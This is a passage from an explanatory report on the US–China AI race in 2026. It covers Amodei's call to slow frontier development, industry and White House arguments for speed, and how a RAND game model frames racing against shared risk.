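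Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks. In the RAND model, a shared view of the danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so even talks that produce no limits could make later limits easier to agree on.

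### Calls to slow down and Washington's response

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could discover that a company was taking dangerous risks, but making all the companies slow down together would still require an agreement or a law.

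Other technology leaders have argued for speed. Rendall and colleagues report that a month before Amodei's proposal, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company subject to a limit has an obvious interest in opposing it, although a company that is ahead may benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead.

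Trump rejected the calls to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China. They also cite a New York Times report that he thought a smart president was all the country needed to control AI. The slogan implies that the race has one prize and no shared harm, the assumption that makes racing the best choice in RAND's model.

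His government has nevertheless agreed to discuss AI accidents with China, so it accepts that some dangers are shared, but not that they justify slowing down. American policy at the end of 2026 is therefore to race while trying to prevent misunderstandings. This may lower the risk of war, but it leaves most of the pressure that racing puts on AI safety.
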